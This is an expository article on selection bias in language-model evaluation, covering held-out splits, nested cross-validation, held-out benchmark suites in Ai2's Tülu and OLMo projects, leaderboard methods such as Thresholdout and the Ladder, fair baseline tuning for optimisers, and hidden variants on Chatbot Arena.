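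Language-model developers usually get far more feedback than Kaggle participants. They have the questions and the correct answers, and they can read every mistake. In Hu and Tang's first experiments, the model also saw mistakes from the selection set. After ten rounds, scores on a 16-question selection set were too high by 16.5 points, compared with 13.6 in later experiments, where the mistakes came from a separate pool. The standard errors of 2.6 and 1.7 points are too large to tell whether seeing the selection set's mistakes made a difference. Training on the validation examples clearly does make a difference, as Bertran and colleagues showed with their agents.

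On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the formula gives a bias of 2.4 points for 80 attempts that disagree on 20% of answers. A team that reuses its benchmark throughout a project can therefore expect to overstate its result by a few points, and by more if chance gains in one model's score carry over to the next.

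## Keeping evaluation data apart from selection

A team can avoid overstating its result by choosing a setting on one set of questions and reporting that setting's score on another. Luck with the first set does not carry over to the second, so the second score is correct on average, no matter how many settings the team tried or how it searched.

Keeping separate data for evaluation makes the reported score less precise. If the team in the filtering example splits its 1,000 questions in half, the standard error of the reported score rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, from about 1.5 points to 2.2. Item noise in the comparison between cut-offs rises by the same factor, so the team is also more likely to choose a worse cut-off.

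Splitting the questions between selection and reporting may not bring the reported score closer to the truth. Suppose that ten equally good cut-offs disagree on 20% of the questions. If the team uses all 1,000 questions for both, the winning score has a typical error of about 2.0 points, including an upward bias of 1.5 points. If it splits them, the typical error is 2.2 points, but the score is as likely to be too low as too high. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid, and the errors cancel when readers average over many papers, whereas the bias does not.

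A large benchmark can be split into one part for choosing settings and another for reporting scores with little loss of precision. A team could choose on 4,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions and report on the rest with a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the full set. Only the chosen setting has to be run on the second part.

All this holds only if the team uses the second half once. If it tests its two best cut-offs there and reports the higher score, that score is again too high, by 0.8 points if the two are equally good. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that a test set used to guide choices becomes an implicit part of training.

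Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score. They used five datasets, three of them from GLUE, and eight models per dataset. For each model, they tried 30 random settings, picked one by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits, training 36,000 models in all. The setting picked by test score always scores at least as high in this comparison, so only the size of its lead is informative. The lead was statistically significant on every dataset but small compared with other sources of noise, such as the choice of split.

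The ranking of the models hardly changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned all of them on the test set. This offers some reassurance about the rankings in older papers that tuned on the test set, but only if the competing models had similar numbers of tuning tries. A model tuned on the test set still has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data.

### Nested cross-validation

With a small dataset, researchers may not be able to spare half of it. Nested cross-validation uses every example for both choosing and reporting, but never in the same round. With ten settings, five outer parts and four inner parts, it works as follows:

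1. Set aside one of the five outer parts.
2. Divide the remaining data into four inner parts. Train each setting four times, leaving out a different inner part each time, and average its scores on the parts left out.
3. Retrain the setting with the best average on all the data except the outer part.
4. Test the resulting model on the outer part.
5. Repeat this for the other four outer parts and average the five test scores.

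The chosen settings can differ between rounds, so the final average measures the whole procedure of tuning and training rather than one setting. Each round takes 41 training runs, for a total of 205.

That is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a language model. Li and colleagues estimated 240 processor hours for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, 205 runs take 49,200 hours, while training each of the ten settings once takes 2,400. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* took about 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost $2.75 million. Doing that 205 times would take 31 years on the same cluster and cost more than $560 million.

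Language models normally don't train on the benchmark questions, so a team can repeatedly change which questions it uses to choose settings and which it uses for evaluation without retraining anything. This removes luck with the questions but not the luck of a single training run, because every round reuses the same models.

### A separate set for choosing checkpoints

Two sets are not enough if a team makes one choice as part of another. For example, researchers often train a neural network over several passes through the training data, test it on the validation set after each pass, and keep the best version. If they then compare designs by these best scores, all the scores are too high.

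According to *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021), this problem led researchers in natural language processing to compare their designs on the test set instead. In a sample of papers from the field's ACL conference, the share that ran fewer than four new models on the test data fell from half in 2010 to a quarter in 2020.

The paper proposes a fourth set, the tune set, for choosing when to stop training. Researchers then use the development set only to compare designs and the test set only to confirm the result. The tune set leaves fewer examples for training, but researchers can return its examples to the training set for the final run and use the development set to choose the stopping point.

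A trial with two parsers, in nine languages each, used 1,000 sentences for each of the three evaluation sets. Choosing hyperparameters on the tune set changed at least one of them in 15 of the 18 cases, but test accuracy changed by only −0.8 to +0.3 points, and none of the differences were significant. The paper's conclusion mentions a clear improvement for one parser that does not appear in its results. The benefit of a separate tune set is a more trustworthy development score.

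A language-model team has the same problem if it judges one filter by the best of ten checkpoints and another by its last checkpoint. Under the earlier assumptions for neighbouring checkpoints, the first filter would gain 0.8 points from checkpoint selection alone. Choosing checkpoints on a separate set prevents this, and so does fixing the stopping point in advance. *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2019) chooses the stopping point using other languages. For example, if two development languages do best after 14 and 18 passes, training in a third language stops after 16.

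### Development and held-out suites

Some open model projects hold out whole benchmarks instead of splitting each benchmark's questions. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this for the fine-tuned models in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the base models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), and again for *Olmo 3*.

| Models | Held-out benchmarks | First run |
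|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, AGIEval English, DeepMind Mathematics, BigCodeBench, IFEval-OOD, HREF | After development |
| OLMo 2 | MMLU-Pro, AGIEval English, TriviaQA, most of GSM8K | Not before release |
| Olmo 3 | MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, LBPP, BigBench-Hard | Not before release |

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues paired a development benchmark with a held-out one in each of five skills. From the first stage of fine-tuning to the last, the smaller model gained 3.9 points on the development benchmarks and 2.5 on the held-out ones. The larger model gained 2.6 points on the development benchmarks and 3.4 on the held-out ones. On average, the later stages also raised scores on benchmarks that had not guided any decision.

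The average hides a failure on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction, and Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD with 52 other kinds. When they removed synthetic training examples written from the viewpoint of invented personas, the IFEval score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6, while the IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0. A 19-point drop is far too large to be luck. The examples apparently taught the model the 25 kinds of instruction without making it better at following instructions in general.

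A held-out benchmark can also underestimate progress. The smaller model gained 12.2 points on MATH but only 3.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, partly because it had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. DeepMind Mathematics didn't require LaTeX, and the scoring program failed to read some of these answers. In coding, the smaller model's held-out score fell from 11.5 to 7.4, a difference of only six problems out of 148.

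Walsh and colleagues report that OLMo 2's gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to held-out ones. GSM8K was only partly held out, because the team used 200 of its 1,319 test problems to choose training data. With GSM8K excluded, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its predecessor by an average of 8.0 points on the six development benchmarks and 11.5 on the three held-out ones.

Comparisons with other developers' models look less favourable. The table includes every open-weight model with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the main comparison and again leaves out GSM8K:

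| Rival | OLMo 2 7B's lead on development benchmarks | Its lead on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −1.5 | −7.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −4.2 | −7.2 |

OLMo 2 did worse on the held-out benchmarks against all five rivals, by an average of 3.7 points. Adding GSM8K back would turn its held-out deficit against Llama into a 1.0-point lead. Tuning to the development benchmarks could explain the worse held-out results, but the rivals may instead be better at the skills those benchmarks test. Walsh and colleagues point out that the rivals' developers may also have used the held-out benchmarks during development.

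*Olmo 3* matches held-out benchmarks to broad skills, so its gains over OLMo 2 are easier to compare:

| Skill and held-out benchmark | 7B: development | 7B: held-out | 32B: development | 32B: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (DeepMind Mathematics) | 13.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Code (LBPP) | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

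Both models improved in every skill on the held-out benchmarks. The code gains were about 6 points smaller there, but LBPP is much harder than the development benchmarks, so the gains are not directly comparable. The results show that the improvements transfer, but not how much selection inflated the development scores.

### New questions, new benchmarks and new training runs

People often treat these three checks as interchangeable, but each one detects a different problem.

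| What is new | What it tests | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the same benchmark | Luck with the questions | The training run was lucky, or the gain is limited to this benchmark |
| Benchmarks | Transfer to other tasks | The training run was lucky |
| Training runs | Luck with the seed and data order | The questions happened to suit the setting, or the gain is limited to this benchmark |

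Hu and Tang's check of self-improvement loops on 64 unused questions belongs in the first row. A check of this kind would not have exposed the problem with Tülu 3's persona data, because new IFEval questions would have used the same 25 kinds of instruction. FineWeb2's evaluation on five unseen languages measured transfer, as a new benchmark does.

New questions measure selection bias only if they are as difficult as the old ones. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the program chosen from several candidates scored 82.3% on the 60 tool-use and coding examples used to choose it, and 77.6% on a pool of 109 examples, 73 of them new. The other candidates dropped by 7 to 8 points, which suggests that the new examples were harder and that the winner's 4.7-point drop is not clear evidence of a winner's curse.

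Selection cannot explain why the losing settings scored lower on the second set. If anything, chance had lowered their scores on the first set, so they should have scored higher on the second. The new examples were harder, partly because they included problems from a higher tier of programming contests. A team can therefore estimate how much of a drop comes from difficulty by testing a few losing settings along with the winner. It must choose the winner before this test, or the second set becomes another validation set.

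### The reusable holdout

A team that may consult its second set only once has nothing left for its next idea. Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult it repeatedly in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers have full access to one set of examples, but only an algorithm called Thresholdout has access to the other, the holdout set. For each model they submit, it compares the accuracies on the two sets:

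1. If the accuracies differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the accuracy on the first set.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the first case, the researchers learn only that they have probably not overfitted by much. In the second, they learn roughly how the model does on the holdout set, but the noise conceals the effect of any single example. Let $n$ be the number of holdout examples, $B$ the budget and $\sigma$ the scale of the noise in the returned accuracy. Replacing one example then changes the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most

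$$e^{2B/(\sigma n)}.$$

The closer this factor is to 1, the less researchers can learn about particular examples and adapt to them. With a budget of five and a noise scale of 1 percentage point, the factor is 2.7 for 1,000 examples, which is weak protection, and 1.1 for 10,000 examples.

The method can handle more models than its budget suggests, because models that have not overfitted use almost none of the budget. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted models it can handle grows with the square of the holdout set's size.

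But Thresholdout is too coarse for most language-model comparisons. The noise it adds when comparing against the threshold has four times the scale of the noise it adds to its answers, or 4 points in this example, so it could easily miss an overestimate of 2 or 3 points and return the inflated score unchanged.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for competitions. The leaderboard displays a participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats the displayed score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the displayed score does not change.

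Suppose the step is 1 point and a participant's submissions score 60.4, 60.9, 62.1 and 61.8. The leaderboard shows 60, 60, 62 and 62. The participant doesn't learn that the second submission was better than the first, or how close the fourth came to the third. This stops the coin-tossing learner described earlier from working, because it needs feedback on whether each program scored above or below 50%.

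Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, even if participants adapt to everything they see. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for this grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many examples. The number needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

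The Ladder limits what participants learn from their scores, but it does not remove ordinary selection bias. If a participant submits ten equally good models from a fixed list, the leaderboard still displays something close to the luckiest score. In the example above, it would show the lucky 62.1 as 62.

Language-model leaderboards seldom use either method, probably because the questions and answers of most benchmarks are public. Developers can compute exact scores themselves as often as they like, so withholding feedback on the leaderboard would have little effect. Small benchmarks are another obstacle. With 1,000 questions, a step large enough to exclude most noise would be several points wide, and the leaderboard would not show many real improvements.

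### How held-out benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being fully held out once a team has seen its scores and starts work on the next model. Olmo 3's development benchmarks included GSM8K, which had been partly held out for OLMo 2, and BigCodeBench, which had been held out for Tülu 3. MMLU-Pro was held out for all three projects, but by the third, Ai2 knew how two earlier generations had scored on it. BigBench-Hard was held out for Olmo 3's base models, although it had guided the development of Tülu 3. The bias is probably small, because a team can adapt much less to one score per generation than to hundreds of scores during development.

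The labels "development" and "held-out" can also lose their meaning when other teams adopt the benchmarks. *OPEN-1B* (2026) applies OLMo 2's labels to its own results, but those labels reflect the OLMo 2 team's choices. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports the same ten benchmarks as a single suite.

A test set wears out sooner when each paper evaluates more models on it. Van der Goot points out that if a test set can support only a certain number of evaluations, the number of papers that can use it is that limit divided by the number of models tested per paper. A limit of 1,000 evaluations would allow 250 papers that test four models each, but only 50 that test 20.

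Organisers can slow this down by keeping the test answers private, which van der Goot thinks should be standard practice. Private answers don't help if researchers avoid the private test, as many did with GLUE. Fregonara and colleagues note that RoBERTa's developers kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the public validation set and reported its score on the same set.

Private tests also require trust in the organisers. Outsiders cannot check the questions for errors, and they cannot see whether some developers had more attempts than others or received the questions in advance. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the organisers must send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

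## Comparing methods fairly and reporting the search

Selection bias cancels out of a comparison when it raises every method's score by the same amount, but many comparisons don't meet the conditions for this. Researchers who defend a tuned validation score by pointing out that their rivals tuned on the same benchmark are therefore only sometimes right. The defence did hold for the models that Fregonara and colleagues tuned on the test set.

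Suppose methods A and B are equally good. One team reports the best of $K_A$ scores for A and the best of $K_B$ scores for B. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the noise that the settings of each method do not share, which is smaller when their scores are more correlated. On average, A appears to be ahead by

$$\text{false lead} = \sigma_A\,\kappa(K_A) - \sigma_B\,\kappa(K_B).$$

This is zero if both methods had the same number of trials and the same unshared noise. In the filtering example, that noise was 1.06 points. If the team tries 20 settings of a new method, all exactly as good as the baseline, the result depends on how many settings the baseline gets:

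| Settings tried for the baseline | Average false lead of the new method | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 95% |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 80% |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 67% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |

The last column comes from counting scores. If the team runs the baseline once and the new method 20 times, each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new method has a 20 in 21 chance of producing the top score.

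A comparison can be unfair even with equal numbers of trials if one method's scores vary more between trials. Suppose the team compares 20 candidates for each method, but the new method's candidates are separately trained models and the baseline's are neighbouring checkpoints that disagree on 5% of 1,000 questions. The new method then appears about a point better, even if the methods are equally good. Unstable training has a similar effect. If the new method's run noise were 1.6 points instead of 0.8, its best of 20 scores would beat a stable baseline's best of 20 by 1.3 points on average.

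Retesting with new questions and new training runs removes the false lead, but the comparison may still be unfair. Suppose each method's settings truly differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 20 settings would then beat a single baseline run at a random setting by 2.7 points on average, and 1.3 points of that lead would be real. The team would have a better model but no evidence that its method is better, because trying 20 settings would have improved the baseline just as much.

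### Optimisers and untuned baselines

One well-documented case of unequal tuning comes from research on optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, and papers on newer optimisers have claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. A speed-up of 2 means AdamW needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss.

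Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, after tuning each one by the same procedure. They used models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The tuning had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.
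2. For six more combinations, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale.
3. They fitted formulas to these best values and used them to set the hyperparameters of the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size gave a loss within 0.003 of the one from the formula's settings.

| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| New optimisers over AdamW, as earlier papers claimed | 1.4 to 2 |
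| AdamW with a tuned learning rate over AdamW with a common recipe, 100 million parameters | up to 2 |
| Best new optimisers over tuned AdamW, 130 million parameters | up to 1.4 |
| The same, 300 to 520 million parameters | about 1.3 |
| The same, 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1 |

Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe in the second row. Tuning only that recipe's learning rate gave as large a speed-up as had been claimed for most of the new optimisers. Soap was one of the few new optimisers whose researchers had tuned the baseline separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

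At 1.2 billion parameters, the new optimiser Muon's remaining speed-up over AdamW no longer improved benchmark scores. With the most training data, Muon averaged 66.98 over ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15.

Luck probably explains little of the inflation in the earlier claims, since loss over a large body of text is much less noisy than accuracy on 1,000 questions. The baselines were worse than they needed to be, so a fresh test set would have shown the same inflated speed-ups.

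Giving every optimiser the same hyperparameters doesn't make a comparison fair either. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. Comparing models partway through training can also mislead, because two optimisers' loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls.

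Careful tuning left some questions open. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat such variants. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. They also tested models only up to 1.2 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the advantage disappears in much larger models.

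### Search spaces that decide the winner

Even careful searches can rank two methods in the wrong order if one search leaves out an important setting. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this by repeating a well-known comparison between Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. When they tuned the learning rates and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD had the higher test accuracy. When they also tuned Adam's $\epsilon$, SGD's advantage disappeared.

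The reason is that Adam divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, where $v$ measures how large that parameter's recent gradients have been. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number and behaves almost like SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. A search that includes large values of $\epsilon$ therefore contains settings close to SGD with momentum, which the default value excluded, so Adam's best result should not be much worse.

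The wider search also gave Adam more trials, and Cooper and colleagues chose the winners by test accuracy, so luck may have contributed slightly to Adam's improvement.

Statistical tests don't solve this problem, because error bars show how much results vary when a team repeats the same search, not how they would change if the team searched a different range of values. In this example, the confidence intervals supported SGD's lead in the narrow search and a tie in the wide one.

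Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They imagine a demon that can run any searches within a computing budget and present only some of the results. A conclusion is safe only if the demon could not have led researchers to the opposite one. They prove that a modified random search can meet this standard, although it guarantees only that conclusions are consistent, not that they are true. In a later thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper gives simpler advice to researchers, to state how they chose the ranges they searched.

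### Expected validation performance

Which method is better can also depend on how many settings a team can try. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed showing this by plotting the best validation score researchers would expect from one trial, two trials and so on, instead of reporting only the best score they found. The plot needs no additional training.

Suppose a team has tried $N$ randomly chosen settings and sorted their scores from the lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to the highest, $v_{(N)}$. To estimate the best of $n$ trials, imagine drawing $n$ of these scores at random and putting each one back before the next draw. The highest draw is no greater than $v_{(i)}$ with probability $(i/N)^n$. Subtracting the same probability for $v_{(i-1)}$ leaves the chance that $v_{(i)}$ itself is the highest, so the expected best score is

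$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{n}\right].$$

For example, suppose five trials of a baseline score 61, 61, 62, 62 and 62, and five trials of a new method score 58, 59, 60, 61 and 64. With $n = 2$, the five scores get weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. The expected best of two trials is 61.8 for the baseline and 61.5 for the new method. Reporting only the best scores, 62 and 64, would hide that the baseline is the better choice for someone who can run only two trials.

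Dodge and colleagues found such a reversal in a sentiment classification task. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, had a higher expected score than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but the neural network had the higher expected score with more trials.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. Because the formula puts scores back, the same trial can appear twice in a draw and leave no room for a better one. With five draws from five scores, the best score is missing about a third of the time. They proposed averaging over all groups of $n$ different trials instead, which removes the bias:

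$$\hat U_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which $v_{(i)}$ is the highest score. The two formulas give these results for the example:

| Trials | Baseline, $\hat V_n$ | New method, $\hat V_n$ | Baseline, $\hat U_n$ | New method, $\hat U_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 61.8 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 61.8 |
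| 3 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 62.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials, the original estimate ranked two classifiers in the wrong order on average for budgets of 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also found that 95% confidence intervals computed by resampling the observed scores, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for a budget of 20 out of 50 trials.

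Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that the original estimate is biased but still recommended it. In their simulations, the unbiased estimate had a higher mean squared error because it varied much more from one search to the next. When they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones for each of two classifiers, the worse classifier scored higher more often under the unbiased estimate than under the original.

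The table shows why. For five trials, the unbiased estimate is the highest of the five scores, so it depends entirely on one result, which may have been lucky. The original formula gives that result only two thirds of the weight. The choice of formula matters mainly when $n$ is close to $N$. A team can avoid the dispute by running many more trials than the budget at which it compares the methods.

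Neither formula removes selection bias, because both estimate the best *validation* score, including the part due to luck. For ten equally good filtering cut-offs, the curve would still rise by about 1.6 points from one trial to ten. The curve can be used to compare methods at equal budgets, where the effect of luck cancels if the methods' scores are similarly noisy. To measure the gain from tuning, a team can keep the weights from the validation ranking but replace each validation score with the same setting's score on a test set. If all settings are equally good, the resulting curve stays flat on average.

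Equal budgets aren't always fair either, since years of earlier experiments may have narrowed the range of settings to try for a popular method. According to *Show Your Work*, if the method with fewer trials wins, tuning it more would not have reversed the result. If the method with more trials wins, its lead may come from the method, the tuning or both.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Readers can't apply that rule if they don't know how many variants a developer tried. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models from the votes of users who compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and were free to publish only the best result. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama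 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

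LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said an earlier figure of more than 100 points came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer may test private variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that finding the best model is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

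The two estimates differ largely because they assume different spreads between variants. Dividing each gain by $\kappa(K)$ gives a standard deviation of about 27 points for the simulation and 5 for the operators' analysis. The simulation also includes real differences in quality, so part of its 50 points would come from choosing a better model.

LMArena is right that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that a 17-point difference is within the expected noise. But noise of that size lets a developer raise its reported score by choosing among variants. The intervals of roughly ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11. Publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores would add 6 points on average, and publishing the highest of 27 would add more than 20.

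New votes reduce this bias gradually. If the score combines votes from before and after release, half the bias remains when there are as many new votes as old ones. The operators promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Calculating the published score only from votes cast after release would remove the bias at once. Singh and colleagues instead want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

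Outsiders can at least calculate how much hidden testing would make a published lead no longer significant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on fixed benchmarks. That amount depends on how similar the hidden variants are. In their examples, 27 correlated variants raised the threshold for a significant lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent variants would.

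Correcting for hidden variants would not change the result for most leads, because only three of the 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers were statistically significant even without the correction. One of the three was the top-ranked model's lead. If its developer had picked that model from 27 variants, the lead would still be significant only if the scores of each pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after further corrections.

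That correlation is easy to overestimate. In one family of five fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 over all questions from two benchmarks but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, had under 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the variance in the average, and the models agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random units, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92. It is therefore uncertain how many hidden variants a lead can withstand, and only the developer can supply the missing facts.

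### What to report

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a tuned result:

- every setting the team tried, with the ranges and the reason for choosing them;
- the data whose scores guided the choice;
- the number of trials for each method, including baselines and abandoned runs;
- the scores on every benchmark, not just the average or the best ones;
- several new training runs of the final setting;
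- a score on data that played no part in any choice.

Parts of this list appear in the current checklists of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language-processing conferences, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

| Information | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and ranges | Search method, results and best values; ranges not mentioned | Hyperparameters and how the team chose them; ranges not mentioned |
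| Data used for choosing | Yes | Data splits, but not which one guided the choice |
| Trials per method | Only the total computing budget | Only computing resources, and whether the project used more than the paper reports |
| Scores on every benchmark | No | No |
| Repeated runs | Error bars, and whether a score is a maximum, a mean or a single run | Error bars and the source of the variation |
| Score on untouched data | Advises against tuning on held-out data | No |

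Neither checklist has an item for the number of trials per method, which is an input to the false-lead formula. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2021 conference included items for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the bounds of each hyperparameter.

The current checklists also require an answer, but researchers may answer "no" and omit the information if they give a reason. NeurIPS, for example, lets them leave out error bars if these would require too much computation. A checklist can still draw attention to omissions that used to be normal. When Dodge and colleagues examined 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

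### The ten cut-offs, reported badly and well

The team with ten cut-offs could write a short report that contains no false statements but still misleads readers. The numbers below are invented, except for the winning score and the average of the ten scores.

> Our quality filter raises accuracy to 62.1%, compared with 60.4% for the existing filter.

Nothing in this sentence reveals that the team tried ten cut-offs for its own filter and ran the existing one once. A better report takes only a few more lines:

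> We tried ten cut-offs for our filter, equally spaced from 0.05 to 0.50 to cover the range used in earlier work, and trained one model for each. The models scored between 58.6% and 62.1% on 1,000 validation questions, with a mean of 60.3%, and we chose the cut-off with the highest score. We also tried ten cut-offs for the existing filter. We then retrained models at each filter's best cut-off with five new seeds and tested them once on 4,000 unused questions. Our filter averaged 60.7% and the existing one 60.4%, a difference of 0.3 points (95% interval: −1.4 to 2.0), so we cannot tell which is better. The appendix lists all 20 validation scores and the results on all eight benchmarks, including three on which our filter did worse.
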